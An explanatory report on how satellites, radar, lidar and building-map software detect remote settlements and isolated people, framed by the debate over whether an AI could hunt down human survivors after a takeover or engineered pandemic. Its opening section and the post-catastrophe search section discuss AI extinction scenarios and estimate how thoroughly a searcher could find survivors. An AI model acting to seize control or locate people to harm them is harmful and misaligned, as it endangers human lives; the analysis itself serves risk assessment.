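# How well satellites and aircraft can find remote settlements and isolated people

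## What the question is and how people are detected from above

Remote sensing means collecting information about the Earth's surface from a distance, mostly with instruments on satellites, aircraft and drones. Governments, aid agencies and researchers use it to map where people live, particularly where the last census is old or missed the smaller villages. Some of these maps mark individual buildings across whole continents, but it is hard to judge how complete they are, most of all for the people outsiders know least about, namely groups that are small, remote, mobile or hiding.

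Completeness matters to a vaccination team that has to reach every hamlet. It also matters to a dispute about artificial intelligence. Several writers doubt that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried, partly because people live scattered over islands, deserts and forests far from any city. The contrary view, set out in steps, runs like this:

1. Any group of people, however remote, leaves signs that show from above: roofs, gardens, clearings, paths, boats, smoke.
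2. Images of those signs already exist, or somebody can have them taken.
3. Software can read all of the images, so a shortage of human analysts no longer limits the search.
4. A searcher with access to the images and the software could therefore locate the groups. Distance alone conceals nobody.

The conclusion follows only if the premises hold for every group, so it would not follow if even one band of people left no visible sign. A claim about "nearly all" groups instead of "all" is much easier to defend and is good enough for most purposes. It may not be enough in the dispute about extinction, where the outcome depends on the last few thousand people.

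### What writers on AI and extinction say about finding survivors

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, described it for general readers in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out, then tried to disprove this by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

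In the nuclear scenario, people would survive largely because they are spread out, and some 12,000 warheads cannot hit everybody. Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone it reached. The "key limitation", in his words, is that some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI would have to infect or kill them some other way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the AI would need follow-up actions to reach isolated groups, at a time when the people who maintain its power supply and machines were dying. The RAND team could not rule out the pathogen scenario. Neither account estimates how hard the isolated groups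 would be to locate. Locating them would not matter in the climate scenario, because enough of the strongest greenhouse gases would leave nowhere habitable.

Forecasters had made a similar case three years earlier. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people, about half of them "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions, estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. The median for 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among experts on AI. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, collected the teams' reasons. One team wrote that tracking down enough people would take enormous resources. Another pointed to two million inhabitants of the Sahara and about ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. A third reason was that an AI would be "unlikely to search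 every small island population and jungle village", since villagers do not threaten it. Evidence about satellites can help show how difficult a search would be, but not whether an AI would have a motive to carry it out.

If 800,000 people survived a pandemic, a searcher would have to find about 99.4 percent of them to leave fewer than the threshold of 5,000. For the two million people in the Sahara, the searcher would have to find 99.75 percent. Few methods of any kind perform at that level, though a searcher could combine several and repeat them.

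Writers on the other side tend to assume that survivors can be found. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament*, suggested that participants rated AI above other extinction risks "maybe because it can deliberately hunt down survivors". He later wrote *AI 2027* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a scenario in which an AI releases biological weapons and drones then "mop up" the few people left, such as those in bunkers and sailors on submarines. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, quotes that passage in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) and argues that better air filtering, rapid detection of new viruses and stronger immune defences would prevent the biological weapons from achieving such a clean victory. He also expects people to be able to defend themselves against small killer drones, but he does not discuss whether the drones could find anyone.

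Two replies try to show that detection is irrelevant. The Existential Risk Observatory, answering RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that an AI needs only to gain control, which takes far fewer deaths than extinction does. It could then kill the survivors by any means and over any length of time. AISafety.info, a site that answers common questions about AI risk, grants in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* that an AI might ignore remote villagers, but holds that they would die anyway as its industry covered the planet or heated it. If that is right, the AI would not need to search for them. The argument assumes an AI that has already taken control and keeps growing without limit, which is a much larger assumption than good satellite coverage.

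People still disagree about how hard it would be to kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week exercise in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group ended with a median estimate of 20 percent for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics with 0.12 percent, hardly closer than they began. One of the main sources of the gap was disagreement over whether killing all humans would stay difficult for an advanced AI. Part of that difficulty is finding them, and there is evidence on how hard that is.

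### The instruments

Optical cameras record reflected sunlight, usually in several colour bands and in the near-infrared, which lies just beyond what the eye can see. Living leaves reflect near-infrared strongly and red light weakly. Bare soil and dry thatch lack this contrast, so a garden plot or clearing stands out from forest even when the hut inside it is too small to make out. These cameras need daylight and a clear line of sight, so cloud or a closed forest canopy blocks their view.

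Radar sends out pulses of radio waves and builds a picture from the echoes. It works at night and through cloud. Calm water reflects the pulse away from the antenna and appears dark, while a wall that meets the ground at a right angle reflects it straight back and appears bright. Metal roofs and metal boats show up well. A low shelter of poles and leaves echoes much like the vegetation around it. Waves a few centimetres long scatter from the upper leaves of a forest, while waves of 20 centimetres or more pass through part of the canopy but usually produce a coarser picture.

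Thermal imaging records the infrared radiation that warm bodies, fires and roofs give off, by day or night. What it can detect depends heavily on distance. A person who covers half a square metre and is 10 degrees warmer than the ground fills one part in 20,000 of a satellite pixel 100 metres wide. This raises the pixel's average temperature by 0.0005 degrees, about a hundredth of the smallest difference a good sensor can register. A thermal camera on a low-flying drone, with pixels of perhaps ten centimetres, records the same person as a distinct warm patch. Fires are hundreds of degrees hotter than their surroundings, so a satellite can detect a burning field that fills a small part of one pixel, though a cooking hearth is usually too small.

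Lidar measures height by timing laser pulses. An echo that arrives one nanosecond later comes from a surface 15 centimetres lower. Over forest, most pulses hit leaves, but some pass through gaps and reach the ground. If an aircraft fires 20 pulses at each square metre and 2 percent get through, the survey has about one ground point for every 2.5 square metres. Software removes the echoes from the trees and maps the ground beneath, including ditches, mounds and old roads, but the map does not show when people last used them. Most such surveys come from aircraft, as the lidars put in orbit so far sample only separate spots along a track.

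Night-light sensors are very sensitive cameras that record light from the Earth at night. The standard ones have pixels several hundred metres wide. They detect street lamps, gas flares, large fires and brightly lit fishing boats, and are used mainly to measure electric lighting. A village without electricity may not appear in their images.

### What one pixel can hold

Spatial resolution is the width on the ground of one image pixel, so a smaller number means a sharper image. A hut measuring 6 by 6 metres covers 36 square metres, about a third of the 100 square metres in a 10-metre pixel. The same hut would fill four 3-metre pixels or 144 half-metre pixels.

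Those areas make detection look easier than it is, because each pixel holds a single value, the average of everything inside it. Suppose the roof reflects 30 percent of the light and the ground 20 percent. A 10-metre pixel that contains the whole hut then has a value of 23.6 percent, which software might distinguish from bare ground in good conditions. If the hut is centred on the corner where four pixels meet, each pixel contains a quarter of it and the difference drops to 0.9 points, which ordinary variation in soil can hide. With half-metre pixels, the hut's outline and shadow are visible and a person can often identify it. A human being seen from above fills about one such pixel, so satellite searches look for roofs, fields and paths, and hardly ever for people.

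### Recall, precision and F1

Testers score a method by comparing its finds with a list of what is really there. Recall is the share of real objects that the method finds, and precision is the share of its finds that are real. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

- Recall = true finds / (true finds + misses)
- Precision = true finds / (true finds + false finds)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

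All three run from 0 to 1. The two columns show how they behave in invented cases. In the left-hand column, a program looks for 100 huts in a farming district. In the right-hand column, it sorts one million one-hectare squares of forest into inhabited and empty. Ten are inhabited, and the program wrongly flags one in every thousand empty squares.

| | Farming district | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| True finds | 72 | 9 |
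| Misses | 28 | 1 |
| False finds | 18 | 1,000 |
| Recall | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.009 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The forest program scores poorly on F1, but it found nine of the ten inhabited squares and cut the places that need a closer look from a million to 1,009. Recall determines whether the claim that distance conceals nobody is true, while precision mostly affects how much work the search takes. Rare targets lower precision even when the software is good, so a score from a crowded district is a poor guide to performance in an almost empty one.

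Test results also depend on whether the testers count buildings or settlements. If a program finds half of all huts, and each hut has an independent chance of being found, it would miss a ten-hut village completely about once in a thousand times and a two-hut hamlet once in four. Real misses are not independent, since huts under the same trees tend to be missed together, but small settlements are still more likely to be missed completely than large ones, and a figure for buildings doesn't show this. Measuring recall also requires a reliable list of what is there. No complete list exists for people who avoid all outsiders, so researchers can only estimate recall from groups that somebody has already found.

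### Four ways to be missed

A settlement can go unnoticed because no instrument ever photographed it. Cloud may have covered it on each pass, or its people may have built it after the last picture and left before the next. Optical cameras also can't photograph a hut under closed canopy, because the image shows only leaves.

Other settlements have been photographed, but nobody has examined the images. Automatic image analysis helps most with this problem. A program may also miss a settlement in an image it has processed, for instance because a thatched roof resembles a tree crown or because the program was trained on images of towns. Finally, an analyst may recognise a settlement but wrongly think it is empty, as can happen with a seasonal camp or a village whose fields look overgrown.

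These losses compound across the four stages, so if 95 percent of settlements pass each one, 81 percent pass all four. More time reduces some losses but not others, which matters if, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues, an AI in control would be in no hurry. If one pass in five is cloudless and the weather on each pass is independent, the chance of getting no clear view in 20 passes is about 1 percent. But where closed canopy blocks the view, 20 more pictures add very little.

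A correct sighting is only detection, which means noticing a sign of people. Confirmation means establishing that people live there now, and it usually takes a second image showing fresh clearing, a low flight or a visit on the ground. Reaching the group is a separate task, with its own aircraft, fuel, terrain and weather to consider. Much of the difficulty Vermeer describes lies in reaching communities that have shut themselves off, and a perfect map would remove only the need to search for them.

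## How often and how sharply satellites photograph the Earth

Finding a settlement in a satellite picture requires one that is sharp enough and free of cloud. Mapping satellites photograph nearly all the land they cross on a fixed plan, so they build up a record even of places nobody has asked about. Other satellites are tasked, meaning they photograph only what customers order. Revisit time is the time between one chance to photograph a place and the next. Tasked satellites take no picture at most of these chances, so a short revisit time does not always mean many pictures.

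### The fleets in late 2026

The US Geological Survey (USGS) and NASA run Landsat, which has photographed the land since 1972. According to USGS's *Landsat Acquisitions*, Landsat 8 and 9 together take over 1,500 pictures a day, each about 185 by 180 kilometres. The satellites' imaging plan includes more than 99 percent of sunlit continental land between 57°N and 57°S. The pictures add up to about 50 million km² a day, though neighbouring ones overlap and many include sea. *Landsat 8–9 Geometric and Radiometric Calibration and Characterization* lists the pixels as 30 metres wide, or 15 metres in the single black-and-white band.

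The European Union's counterpart is the Sentinel series, which the European Space Agency (ESA) operates. Sentinel-1 uses radar and Sentinel-2 takes optical images. ESA rearranged the radar satellites in 2026. Its *Sentinel-1 orbital reconfiguration dates* gives a schedule in which two new satellites, 1C and 1D, together revisit a place every six days, and the older 1A was due to stop on 29 June. Sentinel-2 normally has two satellites, which together revisit a place every five days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Landsat Next on the Horizon*. A third, Sentinel-2A, adds pictures until 31 December 2026 under ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*. Anyone can download Landsat and Sentinel images for free.

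Planet, an American company, photographs the land almost daily with about 130 small satellites. Planet lists the resolution of these images, called PlanetScope, as 3 metres, while NASA lists it as about 3.7 metres.

The sharpest commercial optical pictures come from tasked satellites. Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, has ten. The European manufacturer Airbus has two (Airbus, *Pléiades Neo*), and the American company BlackSky is launching its third generation (BlackSky, *Gen-3*). The Finnish company ICEYE has the largest commercial radar fleet. ICEYE (2026) counted 76 satellites launched by 7 July, and ESA's *About ICEYE* gives 82 for the year. Both figures are for satellites launched, including those ICEYE built for governments. The American companies Umbra, whose radar images Vantor resells, and Capella have smaller radar fleets.

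| Fleet | How it works | Finest resolution | Revisit | Area a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | Mapping, optical | 30 m (15 m black and white) | 8 days | About 50 million km², with overlaps | USGS |
| Sentinel-2 | Mapping, optical | 10 m | 5 days | Most land outside Antarctica every 5 days | Congressional Research Service |
| Sentinel-1 | Mapping, radar | About 5 × 20 m | 6 days | Varies with ESA's observing plan | ESA |
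| PlanetScope | Mapping, optical | 3 to 3.7 m | About 1 day | 200 to 350 million km² | Planet, NASA |
| Vantor | Tasked, optical | 30 cm | Up to 15 times a day | 3.5 million km² at 30 cm | Vantor |
| Pléiades Neo | Tasked, optical | 30 cm | At least twice a day | 1 million km² | Airbus |
| BlackSky Gen-3 | Tasked, optical | 35 cm | Up to hourly | – | BlackSky |
| ICEYE | Tasked, radar | 16 cm | 20 hours on average at the equator | Depends on the mode | ICEYE, ESA |

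Most of the commercial figures are sellers' maximums. Planet gave its daily total as 200 million km² on a March 2025 page and gives it as "up to" 300 million on its current product page. Even the lowest figure exceeds the Earth's land area of about 149 million km², so it may count some places more than once. BlackSky's offer of delivery within 60 minutes assumes 16 satellites in orbit, but Benzinga's *BlackSky Technology Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records only the fifth satellite of the new generation. The 20-hour average for ICEYE is undated and probably describes a smaller fleet than today's.

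Airbus (2026) plans to launch the first of its next generation of satellites in early 2028, with pixels about 20 centimetres across on the ground. A person seen from above would span two or three of these pixels, compared with one or two at 30 centimetres. Huts would be easier to identify, but the total area photographed would not increase much.

### Why sharp pictures cover little ground

Light spreads as it passes through a telescope, and the narrower the telescope, the more it spreads. A telescope 10 centimetres across at an altitude of 525 kilometres, where Planet's satellites orbit, can separate details about 3.5 metres apart in green light. It would have to be more than a metre across to separate details 30 centimetres apart. Planet's satellites measure 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres, which is small enough for the company to launch them by the dozen but too small for them to take images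 as sharp as Vantor's.

A camera also records a limited number of pixels across its path. Landsat's 185-kilometre strip is about 6,200 pixels wide. WorldView-1, a Vantor satellite launched in 2007, records about 35,000 pixels across, but at 50 centimetres each they span only 17.7 kilometres, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*. The satellite must also store every pixel and send it to the ground, and one square kilometre takes about 1,100 pixels at Landsat's resolution and 11 million at 30 centimetres.

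Radar satellites have the same trade-off between detail and area, and ICEYE's can use a different setting for each picture. In the sharpest mode described in ICEYE's *Imaging Modes*, the satellite keeps its radar pointed at a square 5 kilometres on a side for about 25 seconds and resolves details of 25 centimetres. Another mode takes 10 seconds to record a strip of 30 by 50 kilometres at 3 metres. The widest standard picture covers 200 by 300 kilometres at 27 metres. With its radar on continuously, one satellite would need about 6 million pictures and 4.7 years to cover all land in the sharpest mode, or about 99,000 pictures and 11.5 days at 3 metres. Both would take far longer in practice, because the satellite spends most of its time over sea and cannot keep its radar on all day.

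Vantor's figure of 15 visits a day is for the whole fleet photographing one chosen place. A satellite can make one of these visits by tilting to photograph a town well to one side of its track, but it cannot also photograph everything in between. Photographing an area 10 kilometres square 15 times adds up to 1,500 km², a tiny part of the fleet's daily capacity. Doing the same for all land would take 2.2 billion km² of pictures a day, about 640 times the fleet's capacity at 30 centimetres.

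For a single picture of all the land, the shortest possible times are these:

- PlanetScope at 3 metres: 149 / 200 million km² = 0.75 days
- Vantor's whole fleet, including its less sharp satellites: 149 / 6 = 25 days
- Vantor at 30 centimetres: 149 / 3.5 = 43 days
- Pléiades Neo at 30 centimetres: 149 / 1 = 149 days

Vantor (2025) gives the figure of 6 million for its whole fleet. All four times assume that every picture is cloudless, no pictures overlap and the operator serves no other customer. They are therefore lower bounds, and the sharp satellites would take much longer in practice. Even so, a searcher who controlled the fleets for several years could photograph all land at 30 centimetres more than once.

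Restricting the search to one region would save little time. WorldView-1 moves over the ground at about 7 kilometres a second, so a strip 17.7 kilometres wide adds about 125 km² each second. Its stated capacity of 1.3 million km² a day therefore amounts to nearly three hours of continuous photography. The satellite spends about 12 hours a day over the sunlit half of the Earth, but only about three and a half of those over land, so it has little spare time that could be shifted from one region to another. A forest of 6 million km² covers 4 percent of the land and gets about 4 percent of the satellite's time over land, so photographing it would take roughly as long as photographing all the land. Different orbits help somewhat. According to European Space Imaging's *Vantor WorldView Legion Satellites* (2024), four of Vantor's six newest satellites never go beyond 45 degrees north or south, which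 gives them more time over the tropics.

A search would need fewer sharp pictures if it used coarse ones to choose which places to check. Coarse pictures can show a settlement even when its huts are too small to see, because people who farm also clear land. A one-hectare garden fills about 11 Landsat pixels, 100 Sentinel-2 pixels or 1,100 PlanetScope pixels at 3 metres. If software flagged 10,000 places and each needed a sharp picture 10 kilometres square, the pictures would cover 1 million km², or seven hours of Vantor's capacity at 30 centimetres. A million places scattered far apart would need 100 million km² and take a month, so low precision could cancel most of the saving. The first stage also needs good recall, because a hut without a garden would not get a sharp picture if the coarse one showed only trees.

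### Cloud, winter darkness and radar

Suppose a place is clear on 10 percent of daily passes, and each day's weather is independent of the weather on other days. Each pass has a 0.9 chance of failing, so the chance of no clear view in 30 days is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 percent. After 90 days it is less than one in 10,000. On these assumptions, a satellite that passes daily would soon photograph nearly every place that has open sky above it.

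Cloudy days come in spells, so daily images are not independent chances of a clear view. If each spell of weather lasted five days, 30 days would contain only six independent chances, and the probability of no clear view would rise to 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53 percent. Seasons have a similar effect. A place that is clear on 10 percent of days on average might be clear on 18 percent in the dry half of the year and 2 percent in the wet half. The chance of no clear view would then be 0.3 percent in a dry month and 55 percent in a wet one. Less frequent passes also raise the risk. Sentinel-2's normal pair makes about six passes in 30 days, so even with independent weather it has a 53 percent chance of getting no clear view.

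The time of day also matters, because most optical satellites pass over a place at nearly the same local time on every pass. Landsat, for example, crosses the equator at about 10:12 in the morning. If a valley fills with fog every morning, many passes may show only fog, and a daily revisit is much less useful than the formula implies. Vantor's four satellites in lower-latitude orbits pass at varying hours and would have a better chance of a clear view.

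Cloud also leaves gaps in the archive. Software works out the position of each picture by matching landmarks, and Planet attributes about 95 percent of failures at this step to cloud. Until 19 July 2023, the company generally left failed pictures out of its public catalogue, including some that may have shown the ground through small breaks in the cloud. The older part of the catalogue therefore has the fewest pictures of the cloudiest places, and several of the forests where isolated peoples live are very cloudy.

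Cloud does little to hide a permanent village. In the example with two seasons, the chance of getting no clear view during a whole dry half-year is negligible, and software can combine the clear parts of many pictures into one map. Cloud is much better at hiding a camp used for three weeks, or a village whose people have just moved, because a clear picture taken two months late does not show where people were living when it was cloudy.

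Far from the equator, low sun limits optical imaging, as cloud does. Planet photographs only where the sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. At the northern winter solstice, the noon sun is lower than that everywhere north of about 57 degrees latitude, including Stockholm and most of Alaska. Landsat's limit is 5 degrees, which the noon sun fails to reach north of about 62 degrees. People that far north go without routine optical coverage for weeks or months, though snow and warm chimneys may make them easy to detect with other instruments.

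Radar removes both obstacles. Sentinel-1 passes every six days whatever the weather, so a searcher never waits months for a view of a place in its observing plan. But each pixel covers about 100 square metres, and radar images have grainy noise called speckle, so it would probably miss a single hut of poles and thatch. ICEYE's sharpest images could show the outline of such a hut in the open, but only if someone had already chosen to photograph that spot. ICEYE's radar waves, about 3 centimetres long, are too short to reveal huts under closed canopy.

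### Who reads the images

Human analysts are slow, but a government could afford to have them look at all land once. A computer screen of 2 million pixels shows 0.18 km² at a resolution of 30 centimetres. At five seconds per screen, viewing all land would take 1.15 million hours, or about 575 people working for a year. Viewing Planet's daily pictures at the same pace would take about 1,400 people working eight-hour shifts every day. Tired analysts working at that pace would miss a great deal.

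Detection networks now do most of this kind of work. A developer trains one on thousands of pictures in which people have marked the roofs or boats. The network learns which patterns of pixels correspond to the marked objects, then searches new pictures tile by tile and gives each possible find a score. The user chooses the minimum score for a find to count. Lowering it finds more of the real roofs or boats but also produces more false finds. The global building maps described in the next section come mostly from such networks.

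At a resolution of 30 centimetres, images of all the Earth's land would fill 6.3 billion tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. One processor handling 500 tiles a second, a modest assumption for current hardware, would need 146 days to process them, and a hundred would need a day and a half. Taking the pictures would need at least 43 days, so with a hundred processors the imaging would take longer than the processing. A network that wrongly flagged only one empty tile in 100,000 would still produce about 63,000 false finds.

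Image-and-language models take a picture and a question in ordinary words, such as whether a clearing has a path leading to it. They do not need a new set of labelled examples for each kind of object, and they can use context that a plain detector does not. However, they need much more computing per picture and sometimes describe things that are not there. At one image tile a second each, 1,000 processors would take 73 days to process images of all the Earth's land. It therefore makes sense to use these models to check places that a faster network has already flagged. This would reduce false detections, but it could not recover a village that the first network had missed.

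Some satellites now do part of the image analysis in orbit. Planet put Nvidia processors on two of its newer tasked satellites, Pelican 5 and 6, so that they can analyse pictures before sending them down. This is partly because the radio link limits how much a satellite can send. ICEYE's satellites transmit at 140 megabits a second, according to ESA, so a one-gigabyte file takes about a minute, and a satellite is within range of a ground station for only ten minutes or so at a time. A list of what was found takes a fraction of a second to send. The time saved is most useful to someone who needs an answer within the hour, and matters little when the target is a village that will stay where it is for years.

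Satellite operators' recent claims are mainly about speed. Vantor can begin sending a picture to the ground within 15 minutes of taking it. BlackSky advertises automatic detection of more than 35 types of object "of tactical interest", but publishes no recall or precision alongside that number. Aircraft on a runway are also easier to detect than thatched roofs among trees, because they have standard shapes and stand on bare ground where an analyst expects them. The claims are good evidence that software can get through the volume of pictures, but tests of building maps are much better evidence of how many remote buildings it finds.

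### What a search would need after a catastrophe

All of these figures describe fleets supported by staff, electricity and regular launches. In the RAND team's pandemic scenario, most of those staff would be dead or dying. How much of the system an AI would still have depends on the catastrophe and on how much of the upkeep machines had already taken over.

Searching archived images would require the least equipment, because anyone who had copied them could do it without a working satellite. Landsat's archive goes back more than fifty years and PlanetScope's to 2014. They would show nearly every village that stood in the open before the disaster, but not who had survived or where people had fled. Some 800,000 survivors would be scattered among well over a billion buildings, so almost every building on a map would be empty. To find the survivors, searchers would need new images showing fresh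 clearings, tended gardens, smoke or moving boats. Tended land would stand out because untended fields soon become overgrown, but a small group in an ordinary town, surrounded by empty houses, might be harder to pick out than a remote village.

Satellites need equipment on the ground to supply new pictures. According to USGS's *Latest in Landsat September 2026* (2026), one operations centre commands Landsat 8 and 9, five main ground stations exchange data with them, and a centre in South Dakota processes and stores the results. If the operations centre lost power and had no replacement, the satellites would stay in orbit, but nobody could plan new pictures or correct their paths. The commercial fleets have more redundancy. Airbus customers can receive images at their own stations and change their orders until a few dozen minutes before a pass. Seven European governments have bought complete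 systems from ICEYE, including the ground equipment. A disaster that destroyed one country's control centres would leave those in other countries working, and an AI that had already taken over the networks might still control several of them.

Without control from the ground, how long a satellite stays up depends mainly on its height. Thin air at about 500 kilometres slows small satellites enough to bring them down within several years, and sooner when solar activity expands the atmosphere. At Landsat's height of about 700 kilometres, the descent takes decades. Equipment usually fails before a satellite falls, but it can last many years. WorldView-1, in orbit since 2007, is still in Vantor's fleet. If launches stopped, daily coverage would end first, because Planet maintains it by launching new satellites several times a year. If ground control continued, a searcher might still have a few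 years of good daily coverage and perhaps a decade or more of sharp pictures from a shrinking number of satellites. That would be plenty of time for many passes over all land.

Smoke would matter most after a nuclear war, which could put soot from burning cities high into the atmosphere. Sunlight would have to cross the soot on the way down and again on the way back up to the camera. If the layer let through half of the light each time, a quarter would remain after both crossings, and if it let through a tenth, only one percent would. The soot would also scatter light, which would reduce contrast further. A longer exposure can make up for some of the loss, but under the densest soot optical pictures would become poor or useless until the sky cleared, which could take years. Radar would lose almost nothing, because its waves are tens of thousands of times longer than a soot particle is wide.

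A pandemic would leave the sky clear and every satellite intact. Of the scenarios RAND examined, it would give a search from orbit the best equipment to start with, as long as the ground stations and data centres kept running.

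## How global maps of buildings and settlements are made

Companies, universities and public agencies have run detection software over images of most inhabited land, and anyone can download many of the resulting maps. Some show building footprints, the outlines of individual buildings. Others are settlement layers, which mark each grid cell as built on or not, or give the share of it that buildings cover. The makers designed these maps mostly for planners and aid agencies, and worked hard to remove false detections. Someone looking for isolated people would worry more about real buildings left off the map, which can happen at any of several steps.

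### One building on its way into the GlobalBuildingAtlas

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the GlobalBuildingAtlas at the Technical University of Munich. It contains 2.75 billion building footprints, which they call the first complete set for the world.

The team divided the Earth into cells 0.2 degrees on a side, about 22 kilometres at the equator, and kept those where an older map, the Global Urban Footprint, showed any built-up land. They downloaded about 800,000 PlanetScope pictures of these cells, all with less than 10 percent cloud. The pictures were from 2019, or from 2018 where 2019 had no suitable ones. Software combined the clearest parts into one mosaic. At 3 metres per pixel, the house fills 12 pixels.

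A segmentation network then gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to a building. The team trained theirs mainly on outlines from OpenStreetMap, a free world map that volunteers draw largely by tracing satellite images. During training, each pixel adds a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the score the network gave the correct answer. A labelled roof pixel adds 0.11 if it is scored at 0.9 and 2.3 if it is scored at 0.1. The training program adjusts the network slightly to lower the total penalty, and the team repeated this step 160,000 times.

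Before the network processes a picture, software enlarges it fourfold in each direction, so the house now fills 192 small pixels. This allows a finer outline but adds no detail. Pixels that score above 0.5 become "building" and the rest become "not building". If the middle of the roof scores 0.8 and one edge scores 0.4, the map still shows the house, but slightly too small.

The resulting shapes are ragged, and neighbouring houses often merge, so another network tidies them. The team trained it on clean outlines paired with copies containing random errors, so that it learned to correct such errors. A tracing program follows the edge of each shape and stores it as a polygon, and another program removes unnecessary corners.

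Some of these polygons outlined clouds, snow, water or trees instead of buildings. To remove them, the team took the built-up areas in WorldCover, a global land-cover map, widened them with a 250-metre window and deleted every polygon outside them. The house stands beside other houses, so its polygon stays in the dataset.

Finally, the team merged their polygons with other maps, one administrative area at a time. They used OpenStreetMap as the base, except in Africa and South America, where they used Google's map. They then chose one more source for each area, based on how much of the base map's building area it also contained and how much new building area it added. They kept all buildings in the base map and used the other source to fill gaps. The house enters the atlas only if the team chose their own map for its area.

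Most of the final building footprints came from other maps. Google supplied 1.62 billion, OpenStreetMap 0.49 billion, Microsoft 0.43 billion and a map of East Asia 0.07 billion. The Munich network supplied the remaining 0.14 billion, or 5 percent of the total, mostly in Asia.

### How the other maps differ

Google's *Open Buildings* uses sharper pictures, with 50-centimetre pixels. Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021) describe the first version, which covered Africa, in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*. They ran a segmentation network on pictures from different dates instead of one mosaic. This gave 36 billion outlines, which software grouped and reduced to 516 million buildings, an average of about 70 outlines per building.

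Each building in Google's dataset has a confidence score, which is the average of its pixel scores. The current version leaves out buildings that score below 0.65. The network is more reliable in some regions than in others, so a score of 0.65 does not mean a 65 percent chance that the building is real. For each part of the map, Google estimates the minimum score needed for a precision of 80, 85 or 90 percent.

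Microsoft's building footprints come from the images used in Bing Maps. The total was 1.2 billion in Microsoft's *Bing Maps Global Building Footprints released* (2023) and 1.4 billion, after 25 refreshes, in marksblogg's *Microsoft's 1.4 Billion Global ML Building Footprints* (2024). For its earlier American map, Microsoft described a similar process, in which software removed suspicious detections before drawing the outlines. The footprints have no confidence score, according to VIDA's *Google-Microsoft Open Buildings* (2023), which merges both companies' maps, so users cannot choose their own balance between missed buildings and false detections.

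The Overture Maps Foundation merges existing maps. It gives priority to building outlines drawn by volunteers and fills the gaps with machine-made ones, mainly from Google and Microsoft. It publishes a new release every month, but the images used to map a given building may be many years old.

The European Commission's Global Human Settlement Layer estimates the share of each grid cell that buildings cover. Its 2018 map relies on Sentinel-2 images and on training data from several existing maps, including Microsoft's and OpenStreetMap (Lahrichi, Allabadi and colleagues, 2026, *Global Building Area Estimation Products*). The series runs from 1975 to 2030 in five-year steps, but the last images date from 2018. The layers for 2020, 2025 and 2030 are projections from earlier growth, so they cannot show where new villages appeared after 2018.

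The German Aerospace Center (DLR) makes the World Settlement Footprint, which marks each 10-metre pixel as settlement or not. It relies more on change over time than on shape, because a field turns green, ripens and lies bare within a year while a roof looks much the same. DLR's *World Settlement Footprint (WSF) 2019* describes 6 measures of change over time from radar and 25 from optical images. The newer Tracker, by DLR and MindEarth, stores only one date for each pixel, the half-year in which it first counted as built-up, so it cannot show whether people later left. According to ESA's *The World Settlement Footprint Tracker in action* (2026), the Tracker covers July 2016 to January 2026 and is updated every six months.

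Microsoft's TEMPO estimates building density and height for each quarter. Glazer, Hacheme and colleagues (2025), in *TEMPO*, gave a neural network PlanetScope mosaics at 4.7 metres per pixel, along with the density of buildings in Overture. Each estimate covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, 37.6 metres wide. According to Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets*, the 37.6-metre maps are publicly available only for selected areas. The public global maps have 100-metre cells and cover only the last quarters of 2020 and 2023.

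The table combines the makers' descriptions with the release dates that Balogun and colleagues list.

| Map | Coverage | Image dates | Smallest mapped unit | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalBuildingAtlas | Global | 2019 or 2018 for its own detections, mixed for the rest | One building | None planned; released 2025 |
| Google Open Buildings v3 | 58 million km² in Africa, South and South-East Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean | Mixed, up to May 2023 | One building | Three versions, 2021 to 2023 |
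| Microsoft footprints | Most countries, but not China | 2014 to 2023 in the 2023 release | One building | Irregular; 25 refreshes by October 2024 |
| Overture | Global, but uneven | Mixed | One building | Monthly |
| Global Human Settlement Layer | Global | 1975 to 2018, then projections | 10 m cell for 2018, otherwise 100 m | Five-year steps; released 2023 |
| World Settlement Footprint 2019 | 60°S to 78°N | 2019 | 10 m cell | None |
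| World Settlement Footprint Tracker | 60°S to 78°N | July 2016 to January 2026 | 10 m cell | Every six months |
| TEMPO | Global | 2018 to mid-2025 | 37.6 m cell, or 100 m in the public global maps | Quarterly series, only partly public |

### Where remote buildings drop out

The Munich team downloaded pictures only for 22-kilometre cells where the Global Urban Footprint, a map made from radar images of 2011, showed a settlement. If the map missed a hamlet, the team still downloaded pictures of it as long as the map showed a larger place in the same cell. Isolated settlements are therefore the most likely to be left out, including any founded after 2011. Google's map did not depend on this filter, which makes up for part of the loss in Africa and South America.

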